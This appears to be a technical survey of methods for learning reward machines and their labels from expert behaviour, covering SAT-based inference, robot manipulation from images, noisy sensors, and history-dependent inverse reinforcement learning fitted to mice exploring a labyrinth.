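A user can stop at a short trace length if all the machines that fit are policy-equivalent, because the true machine must be among them. This holds only if the user's upper bound on the number of nodes is at least the number in the true machine. Suppose the robot followed the patrol but rested after its second round. Traces of six labels would end before the rest, and the four-node patrol machine would fit them all, so a user who searched only up to four nodes could stop with the wrong machine.

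### A spoiled run that looks like a success

The bad-block example shows that a learner can know the expert's policy exactly and still be unable to determine part of the task's structure. The robot has to build stack a and then stack b without passing through a forbidden arrangement, d. If it succeeds, the true reward machine moves to a success node and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through d, the machine gives a reward of 0.2 and moves to a failure node, where the reward is always 0.

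Once the machine is at either of these nodes, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward. A soft-optimal expert can then gain only the entropy bonus, so it moves blocks at random. It therefore behaves identically after the trace a, I, b, which is a success, and the trace a, I, d, b, which is a spoiled run. Longer traces would not distinguish the nodes either, because the expert continues to act at random whatever happens next.

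With traces of up to eight labels, more than 1,000 four-node machines fitted, because the pairs don't restrict how labels connect the success and failure nodes. For example, a machine that moves from failure to success when the robot builds b after the mistake satisfies the pairs as well as the true machine does.

Only one three-node machine fitted, up to renaming. It merges success and failure into a single final node. The algorithm searches for the smallest machine that fits, so it returns this one.

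The merged three-node machine can still represent the expert's preference for success, because its rewards are attached to transitions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, receiving 1 at every step from arrival onwards is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The merged machine can therefore give a reward of 10 on arrival at building b, 0.2 on arrival at d, and nothing afterwards. In both machines, success is worth 9.8 more than failure on arrival, so the expert makes the same choices before then.

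The merger matters if someone wants to use the machine as a task specification, because making the final node accepting would produce a DFA that accepts spoiled runs as well as successful ones. The two machines could also lead to different behaviour under another discount factor or with short episodes, where a reward of 1 per step might add up to much less than 10.

An observer could tell the two nodes apart if the robot had to act differently as soon as the task ended, for example by returning to its charger after a success but starting again after a failure.

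### From exact probabilities to demonstrations

An observer normally has recordings of the expert instead of exact action probabilities. Shehab and colleagues extend the method to recordings by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state after each trace. The observed frequencies will differ slightly by chance even if two traces lead to the same node, so the method has to distinguish chance differences from real ones.

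It does this with a confidence bound, counting a pair as a negative example only if the difference is too large to be plausibly explained by sampling noise. Shehab and colleagues cite a 2003 inequality by Weissman and colleagues, which limits how far observed frequencies are likely to be from the true probabilities. Applying the inequality to the soft expert in the coffee corridor shows that the learner needs to see about 200 choices after each trace to distinguish going left 43 per cent of the time from 64 per cent, with at most a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

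Some pairs will still be wrong, especially when the method makes thousands of comparisons. A single false pair could rule out the true machine or force the solver to add an unnecessary node. Shehab and colleagues therefore replace the SAT problem with weighted MAX-SAT, in which each constraint from a pair has a weight and the solver can violate some constraints to satisfy the rest. This makes the solver less sensitive to false pairs but can't make up for missing ones.

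They tested the effect of missing pairs on the two stacking tasks, using simulated demonstrations of 20 steps and a 5 per cent significance level. Two solutions mean that the method has found a single machine, since the two later nodes can go in either order:

| Demonstrations | Stacking: pairs | Stacking: solutions | Bad block: pairs | Bad block: solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 | 130 | 4 |
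| 5,000 | 304 | 4 | not reported | not reported |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 | 1,680 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 | 4,771 | 4 |

In the plain stacking task, two machines still fit the data after 5,000 demonstrations. They differ in what happens if the robot has built a and b and then builds a again. In the true machine, it can go straight on to c, but in the other it must first build b again. Both machines still fit after 100,000 demonstrations, and it took a million to rule out the wrong one.

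A million were not enough in the bad-block task. The remaining wrong machine ignores the forbidden arrangement when the robot reaches it partway through the task, so it lacks the rule that makes this task different from the plain one. Shehab and colleagues identify a pair of traces that would correct it. In one, the robot builds the first stack, moves some blocks and builds the same stack again. In the other, it passes through the forbidden arrangement in between. An expert would still be working on the task after the first trace but acting at random after the second. The second trace is rare because the expert also acts at random on the way back to the first stack, and with 60 arrangements it seldom rebuilds that stack.

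The expert's randomness probably increases the amount of data needed. With nine actions and an entropy weight of 1, a completely random move earns a bonus of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, more than the reward of 1 for finishing the stacks, so action probabilities are likely to differ only slightly between nodes. A less random expert would make these differences clearer but produce fewer of the unusual traces that distinguish one machine from another. If the expert never passes through the forbidden arrangement, more recordings won't show what it would do afterwards.

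The theorem differs from learning from recordings mainly in assuming that the learner knows what the expert would do even after mistakes the expert rarely makes. A soft expert gives every action some probability, so it eventually makes every possible mistake, but the learner may have to wait a very long time to see some of them.

### A robot arm

The arm experiment applies the method to a continuous environment. A simulated arm with two joints has to visit three target poses, with 160 steps per episode. Each joint can apply one of five torques, which gives 25 actions. Shehab and colleagues trained the expert for 20 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They started the arm from random positions and speeds, because training only from nearly straight positions led to poor performance.

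The method needs a finite set of states, so the joint angles were divided into steps of 10 degrees and the angular velocities into steps of 0.25 radians per second. This gives about 17.4 million states. Even a million full episodes would contain only about nine decisions per state on average, before those decisions are divided by trace. An arm doing a task visits some states much more often than others, so the comparisons that matter have more data than average, but most states have little or none.

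PPO doesn't produce an exactly soft-optimal policy. This could affect the rewards, because the final IRL step assumes soft optimality, but it doesn't affect the memory test, which requires only that the expert's choices depend on the state and the node. The same problem arises with living experts, and Shehab and colleagues adjusted the IRL step when they fitted a machine to recordings of mice in a maze.

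Dividing the states into cells creates a more serious problem for the test. Two traces may bring the arm into the same cell at slightly different angles and speeds, and this alone may make the expert act differently. The learner would wrongly treat this difference as evidence of memory. Shehab and colleagues avoid this by choosing each of the expert's actions as if the arm were exactly at the centre of its cell, so its action probabilities are the same throughout the cell.

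That is possible with a simulated expert but not with a person, whose actions would depend on the arm's actual position. Smaller cells would reduce the problem but leave fewer recorded decisions in each. A learner using human demonstrations would therefore have to allow for differences within a cell, as well as sampling noise, before attributing a change in behaviour to the task.

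## Learning the events along with the machine, from raw states and from camera images

A person chose the labels for all the automata and reward machines so far, and that choice already solves part of the problem. In the coffee corridor, the labels mark the counter and the office as possibly relevant and the hallway as irrelevant. In the patrol of four rooms, giving four cells the same label A marks the robot's position within the room as irrelevant. Poorly chosen labels can also mislead the learner. SMIRL could build location D into its automaton only because D had a label.

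Without the labels, the learner also has to decide which of the four labels each of the patrol's 16 cells has. Even with the first cell's label fixed, the search then covers about a billion possible labellings for each of the 4.3 billion possible transition tables.

### Labels as unknowns

Shehab and colleagues address this larger problem in their 2026 work on raw state trajectories. The learner receives the environment's dynamics and the expert's exact action probabilities after every history up to a certain length. A history is the sequence of cells the robot has visited, with no labels.

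The test for memory is the one Shehab and colleagues used with known labels, applied to histories instead of traces. A SAT solver again searches for a machine that fits every pair of histories after which the expert acts differently in the same cell.

The solver now has a second set of true-or-false variables, in which $L_{pk}$ is true when cell $k$ has label $p$. Let $B_p$ be the machine's transition matrix for label $p$, and let $m$ be the number of labels. The transition matrix for entering cell $k$ is then

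$$M_k = (B_1 \wedge L_{1k}) \vee \cdots \vee (B_m \wedge L_{mk}).$$

Each cell has exactly one label, so only one bracket contributes and $M_k$ equals that label's matrix. The constraints from the pairs are the same as before, with these matrices in place of the label matrices.

In the coffee corridor, the expert behaves differently in the hallway at the start than when it returns there from the counter. If the counter and the hallway had the same label, both histories would contain only that label, and a non-stuttering machine, which ignores immediate repeats, would end at the same node after both. The counter therefore needs a different label from the hallway, and the learner infers this from the expert's behaviour alone.

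This evidence can distinguish two labels only if they cause different transitions in the machine. In a task that needs no memory, such as reaching one marked cell, the expert's behaviour in a cell never depends on the history, so there are no pairs and every labelling satisfies the solver's constraints. Only the later IRL stage, which finds the rewards, could then identify the marked cell.

The user also has to give the solver an upper bound on the number of labels. Shehab and colleagues point out that one label per cell is always enough. But with spare labels, the solver could split room A between two labels that have the same effect, so it might not recover the rooms as a person would draw them.

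They tested the method on two tasks, the patrol and a pick-and-drop task, in a four-by-four grid where the robot sometimes slips. In the pick-and-drop task, the robot goes back and forth between a pickup location and a drop-off location and has to avoid a danger zone of four cells. Using all histories of up to nine cells, the solver recovered the correct machine and the correct grouping of cells in both tasks. It also recovered the patrol when the rooms had irregular shapes like Tetris pieces.

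The solver returned 12 solutions for pick-and-drop and 36 for the patrol, which differ only in the names of nodes and labels. In the patrol, three nodes can swap names with each other, and so can three labels, which gives $6 \times 6 = 36$. The count also implies that the solver had exactly four labels to assign, since a fifth would have created more solutions. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can infer from behaviour which cells belong together when it knows how many groups there are.

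### Choosing which histories to ask about

Without labels, the learner can't compress a walk through room A into a single A, so the number of histories grows very quickly. The patrol has about 382,000 histories of up to nine cells and 414 million pairs of histories in which the expert acts differently after one than after the other. The solver received a random sample of 5,000 pairs for each final cell and still took about two hours, compared with less than a second when the labels were known.

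Most of these histories are redundant. If the last few steps of a history leave the true machine at the same node, the longer history can't rule out any candidate that the shorter one left standing. Shehab and colleagues therefore start with short histories, find the machines that fit, and then ask only about longer histories that could tell these candidates apart:

1. Draw a random sample of the surviving candidates, for example 100 of them.
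2. For each sampled candidate, search for pairs of slightly longer histories that end in the same cell and, according to that candidate, at the same node.
3. Count how many of the sampled candidates put each pair at the same node and how many put it at different nodes. The best pairs split the sample in half.
4. Look up the expert's action probabilities after the 250 best pairs. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, add the pair to the solver's constraints.
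5. Solve again, and repeat with longer histories until the remaining candidates differ only in names.

For the patrol, histories of up to six cells left 1,152 candidates. If each machine appears under 36 sets of names, the candidates include only 32 different machines, and five ideal pairs could reduce them to one.

The process is less efficient than this because a pair of histories rules out candidates only when the expert acts differently after each one. In that case, every candidate that put the two histories at the same node is wrong. Identical actions rule out no candidates, since an expert may behave the same way at two different nodes.

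Choosing the pairs still worked much better than asking at random. In the pick-and-drop task, histories of up to three cells left more than 150,000 candidates, of which Shehab and colleagues kept 10,000. With samples of 100 candidates, all 15 trials converged to the correct machine once histories reached 12 cells. With samples of 50, the method needed histories of 18 cells. Random questions had made no real progress by 20 cells.

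In the patrol, 96.6 per cent of 30 trials had converged by length 13 with samples of 200 candidates, and 83.3 per cent had converged with samples of 100. With random questions, an average of 378 candidates remained. The savings over using every history were:

| Patrol | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 cells | 13 cells |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
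| Pairs with different behaviour | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Time spent finding pairs | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| Solver time | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Memory use fell by a factor of nearly 170, but total time only halved. Almost all the solver time in the last column, about 2,350 seconds, was spent on the starting problem with histories of up to six cells, which the active method also has to solve in full.

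These questions are only about how the expert would behave, so the answers contain no reward information. In Memarian and colleagues' method, by contrast, the answers show whether a sequence completes the task. The questions here can also cover situations that seldom occur in demonstrations, such as being wet in the recharging grid.

A real expert would find the questions hard to answer, however, because each answer is the exact probability of each action after a history that the learner picks. The learner can look these probabilities up if the expert is simulated, but a person would have to go through each history many times while somebody recorded what they did next. In the coffee corridor, telling two moderately different behaviours apart took about 200 observed choices after each trace. At that rate, comparing 250 pairs of traces would require 100,000 choices every time the histories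 became one cell longer.

The method also needs a small, finite set of states. Shehab and colleagues describe it as a foundational step, not yet a complete practical solution. They suggest estimating the expert's probabilities from recordings, as they did when the labels were known, and using pretrained models to find labels in sensor data.

### Machines built from feature detectors

A camera hardly ever records the same image twice, whereas a robot in a grid can return to exactly the same cell. A learner that works from images must therefore first decide which images count as the same situation. Two methods for robot arms do this by turning recorded demonstrations into a small set of block arrangements.

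*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2021) uses detectors that a programmer wrote. In a task with three coloured blocks, the detectors indicate whether each block is in the gripper, on the table or in its own bin. The method makes a node for every combination of these facts that occurs in the demonstrations. It draws an arrow from one node to another whenever the second follows the first in a demonstration.

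The rewards depend on distance to the goal in this graph. A node $u$ that is $d$ arrows away from the goal has potential $\Phi(u) = \gamma^d$, and moving from $u$ to $u'$ earns $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$. A step towards the goal earns exactly 0, and anything else earns a negative reward.

Stacking one red block on another takes two actions, a pick and a place. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the potential is therefore 0.49 at the start and 0.7 when the gripper holds a block. A correct pick earns $0.7 \times 0.7 - 0.49 = 0$. Trying to place a block with an empty gripper changes nothing and earns $0.7 \times 0.49 - 0.49 = -0.147$.

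The agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-value of every possible action. It receives an image of the table from above and chooses where to pick or place. Camacho and colleagues found that such a network had surprising difficulty with the two red blocks, even with the dense rewards above. The table compares the correct Q-values with the highest values that the networks gave to a pick and to a place during an episode:

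| Situation | Action | Correct value | Network told the node | Network not told the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both blocks on the table | pick | 0 | −0.021 | −0.073 |
| both blocks on the table | place | −0.147 | −0.152 | −0.090 |
| one block in the gripper | pick | −0.21 | −0.355 | −0.150 |
| one block in the gripper | place | 0 | −0.061 | −0.112 |

Without the node, the network rates the right action only slightly above the wrong one, so a small error can make it pick when it should place. The image shows which action is right, because one red block is on the table instead of two. But the network learns that red pixels are good places to act and doesn't learn to count the blocks.

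Two variations of the task support this explanation. When one block was bigger than the other, the network could learn the task without the node. In the other variation, which is possible only in simulation, the blocks changed colour whenever the gripper was holding one, and the network learned as well without the node as with it.

The hardest test was putting the three coloured blocks into their bins. The network learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps when it had both the node and the dense rewards. With the dense rewards alone, it needed 10,000 steps to reach an acceptable success rate, and with the node alone, it never learned a good policy.

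### Finding the subgoals in video

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, remove the hand-written detectors. They assume that an expert's video contains more frames of the subgoals than of the moments in between, so a subgoal should appear as a dense cluster of similar frames. Their method has five steps:

1. A camera in front of the robot records the demonstrations, and the method crops each frame to the table.
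2. A neural network that was trained to recognise objects in photographs converts each frame into a list of numbers, its features.
3. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN looks for dense groups of frames with similar features. It works out the number of clusters itself and ignores isolated frames.
4. For each cluster, the method selects the frame closest to the centre as a prototype. Each prototype becomes both a label and a node. The label holds in any new frame whose features are close enough to the prototype's.
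5. The method follows each demonstration through the labels and adds an arrow whenever one subgoal follows another.

The rewards use the same potential as before, plus 1 for reaching the goal. A person can look at the prototypes and see what each node stands for, which is harder when the labels are clusters of numbers.

Baert and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm with five tasks: stacking two or three blocks, placing two or three blocks at given locations, and building a three-block pyramid. A scripted expert provided the demonstrations. Stacking needed only one, because the blocks have to go on in a fixed order. Placing three blocks needed six, one for each possible order.

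The number of demonstrations needed grows quickly because the machine contains only arrows that appear in the demonstrations. With four blocks, covering every arrow would take at least 12 demonstrations. The method cannot infer that the order of the fourth block probably doesn't matter if the order of the first three doesn't.

The method found the correct machine in all five tasks, but Baert and colleagues tuned three settings separately for each one: how close frames must be to belong together, how many frames make a cluster, and how closely a new frame must match a prototype. The minimum cluster size ranged from 15 to 110 frames. This minimum matters because the clustering relies on how long the robot stays in one position. A pause halfway through a movement to avoid a collision could produce a cluster and become a subgoal. The experiments don't show how well the method would work on a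 new task with settings chosen in advance.

Baert and colleagues then trained a deep Q-network on each learned machine and compared it with one trained on a correct machine that had access to the blocks' true positions. They measured the reward per episode and the distance of the blocks from their targets, not a success rate. Over ten runs, the two agents mostly learned at a similar speed and placed the blocks about equally well. When stacking three blocks, the agent with the correct machine reached a higher reward. When placing three blocks, the agent with the learned machine was more accurate, but only because two runs with the correct machine failed.

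Matching errors also caused some failures. Sometimes the robot placed a block correctly but the new frame didn't match the prototype closely enough. The machine then stayed at its old node, and the robot could remain stuck until the end of the episode.

### Whether these machines remember anything

Shehab and colleagues cite the two robot-arm methods but object that work of this kind often covers only single-stage tasks, where the reward machine mainly makes the reward denser. Placing three blocks takes several steps, but only the final arrangement counts, and a robot with no memory could tell which block to move next by looking at the table.

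The objection fits the way Camacho and colleagues build their machine. A given combination of detected facts always leads to the same next node, whichever node the machine is at, so the node summarises the current situation and contains no information about the past. Camacho and colleagues say the construction assumes a Markovian task and suggest combining it with other methods when the task isn't Markovian. The results with the colour-changing blocks also support the objection, since the node stopped helping once the same information was easy to see.

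Baert and colleagues' machine has slightly more memory. When a frame matches no prototype, the machine stays at its current node, which records the last subgoal it registered. This would be enough for the coffee corridor, where the robot only has to remember that it has been to the counter. But each subgoal has a single node, so the machine can't distinguish a first visit from a second. If the task were to visit regions 0, 1, 0 and 2 in that order, both visits to region 0 would lead to the same node. That node would have arrows to both region 1 and region 2, so the machine would accept a robot that skipped region 1.

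Both methods take the nodes and arrows from the demonstrations and the rewards from the designer's formula, rather than inferring the rewards from the expert's choices. This makes them simple and lets them work with few demonstrations, but they don't model why the expert took one route and not another. IRL could distinguish a detour that serves a purpose from one that doesn't, whereas a clustering method treats both as part of the task.

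The objection matters less for training a robot. In the three-bin task, giving the network the node as input, in addition to using dense rewards, cut the training time by about a factor of five, which is useful whether or not the task needs memory. Baert and colleagues did not test an agent without a machine, so their results don't show how much their machine helps.

### Learning the labels from rewards

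Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn labels from images in tasks that do require memory, but their learner observes rewards. A neural network looks at each state and gives a probability for each label. The machine's transitions are probabilities as well, so the learner keeps a probability for each node instead of a definite node. If $\tilde q_{t-1}$ is the vector of node probabilities before a step, $\tilde p_j$ is the probability of label $j$ and $T_j$ is the transition table for that label, the new probabilities are

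$$\tilde q_t = \sum_j \tilde p_j\,\big(\tilde q_{t-1} T_j\big).$$

Suppose the coffee machine is certainly at $u_0$, and the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to an image showing the counter and 0.1 to it showing the hallway. The new vector then assigns 0.9 to "carrying coffee" and 0.1 to "no coffee yet".

Because every part of this calculation is smooth, standard gradient descent can train the labels, transitions and rewards together. The model predicts the reward at each step of an episode, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and observed rewards. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the result behaves more like an ordinary machine.

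Dewidar and Umili tested this on navigation tasks with rules such as visiting some items in order and avoiding others. The learner received either the agent's coordinates or a 64-by-64 image. It generally collected more reward than agents with a recurrent neural network, which has memory but no explicit nodes. Allowing 30 nodes instead of 5 made little difference. They set the number of labels to its true value of 5, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Shehab and colleagues' patrol experiment had the same advantage.

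The improvement was largest in tasks with a rule to avoid certain items. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate negative reward for breaking the rule, which gives the learner frequent and clear feedback. Demonstrations would lack this feedback, because a good expert avoids the items, so the recording contains no penalties. To learn from demonstrations, the model would have to predict the expert's actions instead of the rewards, which requires solving a planning problem for each version of the machine during training.

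### Sensors that make mistakes

Even when a designer has chosen the right labels, the sensors that detect them can be wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose an office grid has 108 cells, two of them have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time. If the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the robot is really at a coffee machine is only

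$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65,$$

because the 106 other cells produce so many chances for a false alarm.

The method, Prob-IRM, therefore keeps a probability for each node. To learn the machine, it draws ten definite traces from each uncertain one, so that likely versions appear more often. A logic-based learner then looks for a simple machine that explains most of these traces. The learner is penalized for each trace it leaves unexplained, but it can still ignore a few strange ones that are probably sensor errors. If the machine's predictions about how episodes end become too inaccurate, the method learns a new machine.

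The tests used sensors that were right 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the time, with noise only in the sensors for the first events in each task. Prob-IRM learned to deliver coffee, and to deliver coffee and mail, about as well as an agent with a correct hand-made machine. An older method that treats every sensor reading as true did well without noise but much worse with it. Prob-IRM also worked in a continuous world where the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in order.

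With sensors that were right 80 per cent of the time, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to do worse at four and did much worse at five. At that accuracy, five detections in a row are all right only about a third of the time, so the learner gets few error-free examples of success.

In one test with three noisy sensors, the learned machine did better than the hand-made one. False readings gradually pushed the hand-made machine toward the state that means the coffee has been delivered, which could end the episode too early. The learned machine moved toward that state more slowly.

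Prob-IRM learns from the agent's own actions rather than from demonstrations. The agent always receives correct information about whether an episode has ended in success, failure or neither, with rewards of 1, −1 and 0 respectively. These outcomes let the learner recognise a bad trace. For instance, if the sensors miss the coffee in a successful delivery, the success suggests that the trace is missing something.

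A demonstration without rewards offers no such check, and label errors would also undermine the test that Shehab and colleagues use to detect memory. If a sensor sometimes misses the coffee, some recordings with coffee will have the same trace as recordings without it, so the expert's apparent behaviour after that trace will be a mixture of two behaviours. Two traces that should lead to the same node may be followed by different mixtures, and the test would then wrongly put them at different nodes.

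In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), the user describes the task in words, so the method needs neither observed rewards nor expert demonstrations. A language model turns the description into a reward machine and a list of labels. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then identifies which labels hold in each image. In three test environments, including robot manipulation, agents trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with existing methods that get rewards from vision-language models.

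The vision-language model also makes mistakes, so this method keeps a probability for each node too. To set these probabilities, Parac and colleagues estimate how often the model is wrong about each label, which requires recordings with the correct labels. The method also reduces errors by building physical facts into the machine. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, a mistaken report that it is open can't move the machine forward while the drawer is still locked.

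## Fitting history-dependent rewards to the behaviour of mice

In almost all the experiments so far, researchers chose the expert's reward, so they could check what the learner recovered against it. They can't do this with a mouse, because its reward is unknown. They can still test a model on moves that weren't used to fit it, but quite different explanations may predict those moves about equally well.

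### The labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave each of 20 mice, one at a time, free access to a dark maze for seven hours. A tunnel from the mouse's cage leads to a junction with two branches, each branch leads to another junction, and so on for six levels. This makes 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. One dead end has a water port, which releases a small drop when the mouse pokes it and then stays off for 90 seconds.

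Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only at the port. The other ten had water in the cage and got none from the port. Rosenberg and colleagues excluded one mouse that barely entered the maze. It must have come from the second group, because all ten thirsty mice found the port.

An infrared camera under the floor filmed the mice, and most of the analysis uses only the order in which they reached the 127 junctions and dead ends. A mouse in the maze makes about 2,000 choices an hour. The thirsty mice learned an efficient route to the port after about ten drops of water. Late in the night, about 75 per cent of their trips from the entrance to the port took the shortest route of six steps. On many of those trips they got no water because the port was still off.

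The 90-second timer makes the reward non-Markovian, because the same poke sometimes produces water and sometimes doesn't. A reward machine could represent this with two nodes, "ready" and "waiting", if a label marked when the port came back on, but the sequence of places has no such label. At 2,000 choices an hour, 90 seconds is about 50 moves, so a machine that reads only places would need a long chain of counting nodes, and it would still be wrong whenever the mouse sped up or stopped to groom.

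### A reward machine for mice

The demonstrations in the journal version of Shehab and colleagues' paper include real data from experiments with mice. Their published code keeps the fourth experiment in a folder named after a labyrinth, which suggests but does not confirm that they used Rosenberg and colleagues' recordings.

According to Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) cut the Rosenberg recordings into 238 stretches of 500 moves for *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*.

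The mouse data contain 119,000 moves in total, which isn't many for Shehab and colleagues' memory test. In their simulated stacking task, 5,000 demonstrations of 20 steps, or 100,000 moves, still left two different machines as possible solutions. Weighted MAX-SAT helps when behaviour is inconsistent, but not when comparisons are missing.

Mice may also violate the test's assumption that the expert's choices depend only on the state and the machine's node. A mouse that is still learning the maze may choose differently at the same junction an hour later. Pooling data from several mice could also make the test indicate memory that none of them has. Suppose one mouse tends to enter the left half of the maze first and hurry home, while another tends to enter the right half first and linger. The trace then helps to predict what happens at a junction they share, because it indicates which mouse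 is moving.

### Rewards that switch

Ke and colleagues don't look for a machine. Their model, SWIRL (switching IRL), assumes that the mouse is always in one of a few hidden modes, such as seeking water or heading home, and that each mode has its own reward function. At each step:

1. The mouse chooses an action $a_t$ using the policy $\pi_{z_t}$ for its current mode $z_t$. This policy comes from the mode's reward $r_{z_t}$ through the soft Bellman equations.
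2. The maze determines the next state.
3. The mouse stays in its mode or switches, with probability $P_z(z_{t+1}|z_t,s_t)$.

The switching probability depends on the mouse's location because location partly indicates how long ago the mouse last drank. A mouse that has just drunk is still near the port and is likely to want something else, while a mouse far from the port has probably been away for a while and may be thirsty again.

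Each mode's reward and policy can also depend on the last $L$ states, written $s_t^L$. Leaving out the maze's own transition probabilities, the probability of a recording together with a particular sequence of modes is proportional to

$$p(z_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{z_t}(a_t|s_t^L)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P_z(z_{t+1}|z_t,s_t).$$

The modes are unknown, so Ke and colleagues fit the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current rewards and switching probabilities to estimate how likely each mode was at each moment of the recording. The second adjusts the switching probabilities to fit those estimates, and each reward to fit the moves that probably belong to its mode.

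With one mode and $L = 1$, this model is ordinary maximum entropy IRL. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) corresponds to another special case, with several modes but no dependence on location or earlier states. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) instead lets the reward weights vary over time.

Ke and colleagues call SWIRL the first IRL method with history-dependent policies and rewards. That may be true of work on animals, but in 2020 Memarian and colleagues had already learned a reward that depended on history through an automaton's current node.

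Sheng and colleagues object that the window of recent states doesn't scale. With 127 places and $L = 2$, the enlarged model has $127^2 = 16{,}129$ states, one for each ordered pair of places. A mouse can only move between neighbouring places, so the maze's 126 corridors allow only 252 of these pairs. But a window long enough to cover the timer, about 50 moves, would still require far too many states.

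A window of two states mostly adds the direction of travel. Regardless of its goal, a mouse that reaches a junction from the entrance is more likely to continue inwards than one that arrives from a dead end. Rosenberg and colleagues found that local turning rules, which don't require memory of all the places visited, largely explain how the mice explore. A two-state window could therefore predict behaviour better because it captures the mouse's direction, much as the car's hidden speed could look like memory in the parking task.

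### Predicting unseen moves

Ke and colleagues report that SWIRL outperforms versions without history dependence on two sets of animal recordings. Sheng and colleagues developed PRISM, which replaces the window and the switching probabilities with a small recurrent neural network. The network processes the trajectory step by step and outputs a probability for each mode. They compared PRISM with SWIRL and two single-reward methods on the labyrinth data, using five-fold cross-validation, in which every trajectory is held out of training once.

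PRISM had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on the held-out data, compared with −0.73 for the two-state version of SWIRL. If these are averages per move, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52 per cent, and SWIRL about 48 per cent. Both single-reward methods, inverse action-value iteration and maximum causal entropy IRL, scored lower than PRISM.

The score of −0.73 looks less impressive when compared with guessing. Guessing evenly among the three exits of a junction scores $\ln(1/3) \approx -1.10$, but dead ends are easier because the mouse can only turn back. A random walk through the tree would make about a quarter of its moves from dead ends, so a guesser who knew the layout would average about −0.82 on it. This baseline is rough, because real mice don't walk randomly and the value depends on how a model encodes moves.

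PRISM's advantage over SWIRL may also be partly artificial. In the labyrinth experiment, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. If the held-out score uses the same input, the action being predicted can influence which mode is used to predict it. Including only earlier actions in the input would give a fairer comparison.

Both models learned modes that look like seeking water, going home and exploring, but the number of modes was partly a choice. PRISM's held-out score kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added modes. They settled on three because the gains levelled off from four modes onward, the maze has two obvious destinations, and SWIRL's main results also used three.

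A simulation in the same paper shows why a good likelihood isn't enough to establish that the recovered rewards are accurate. An agent in a five-by-five grid heads for a goal, but each time it hits a barrier, a hidden frustration counter goes up and makes it more likely to give up. A model whose modes switch without regard to the counter predicted held-out moves almost as well as PRISM, but its recovered reward for the "give up" mode was noticeably worse. Sheng and colleagues could tell only because they knew the true reward in the simulation. The true reward is unknown for mice, so there they could have compared only the two models' similar likelihoods.

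### Nodes and hidden modes

The trace determines which node a reward machine is in, but a hidden mode can change without any visible event, so an observer has to infer the mode from the mouse's behaviour.

Suppose a water-seeking mouse takes the correct exit at a junction 90 per cent of the time, while an exploring mouse picks each of the three exits equally often. If both modes are equally likely at first and the mouse doesn't switch, one correct turn raises the probability of water-seeking to 73 per cent, and three in a row raise it to 95 per cent. SWIRL also uses later moves, so its estimate of the mode at one junction depends partly on where the mouse went next. This is fine for describing a recording, but later moves aren't available when predicting what the mouse will do.

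The frustrated agent shows how the two kinds of memory differ. Its chance of giving up is 15 per cent after one barrier, 30 after two and 45 after three. If it gets one chance to give up after each barrier, about a third of agents are still heading for the goal after the third ($0.85 \times 0.70 \times 0.55 \approx 0.33$), and the rest have given up. The same trace leads to both behaviours, so no single node can represent them. A reward machine could count the barriers, but it would have to treat behaviour after each count as a mixture of the two.

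If all the switching probabilities are 0 or 1, the visited places determine how the mode changes, much as labels determine how a reward machine moves between nodes. Even then, SWIRL differs from a reward machine in how the expert plans. When the coffee robot plans on the product, it goes to the counter because it can foresee the reward for delivery, although the pickup itself earns nothing. SWIRL computes each mode's policy from that mode's reward alone, so a "fetch coffee" mode would need its own reward at the counter. SWIRL therefore can't separate things the animal wants from steps towards them. If a mouse went home only to wait for the port to come back on, it would seem under SWIRL to value being at home.

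### Why a mouse's behaviour might depend on its past

A thirsty mouse typically drinks, goes elsewhere and comes back later. There are at least three explanations for this:

- The task requires memory. The mouse has learned that the port stays off for a while after each drop, and it keeps track of the time.
- The mouse lacks information about the world. It can't tell from a distance whether the port is on, so it acts on a belief that changes with what it has tried.
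- The mouse's wants change. Drinking reduces its thirst, which then builds up again.

The boundary between the first two depends on how the observer defines the state. If the state includes whether the port is on, the water reward is Markovian again, but the mouse can't see part of the state. *Learning Reward Machines* describes a similar case, in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each cookie it eats. A trivial machine predicts this reward perfectly, but the agent still needs memory to solve the task.

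Recordings from the standard protocol can't easily separate these explanations, because the time since the last drink affects the timer, the mouse's belief and its thirst together. Changing the port would help. The likely effects, once the mice had got used to each change, would be:

| Change | Mouse keeps track of the timer | Mouse is unsure whether the port is on | Mouse's thirst changes |
|---|---|---|---|
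| Longer time-out | stays away longer | checks less often at first | returns when thirsty, whether or not the port is on |
| Larger drops | little change | little change | stays away longer |
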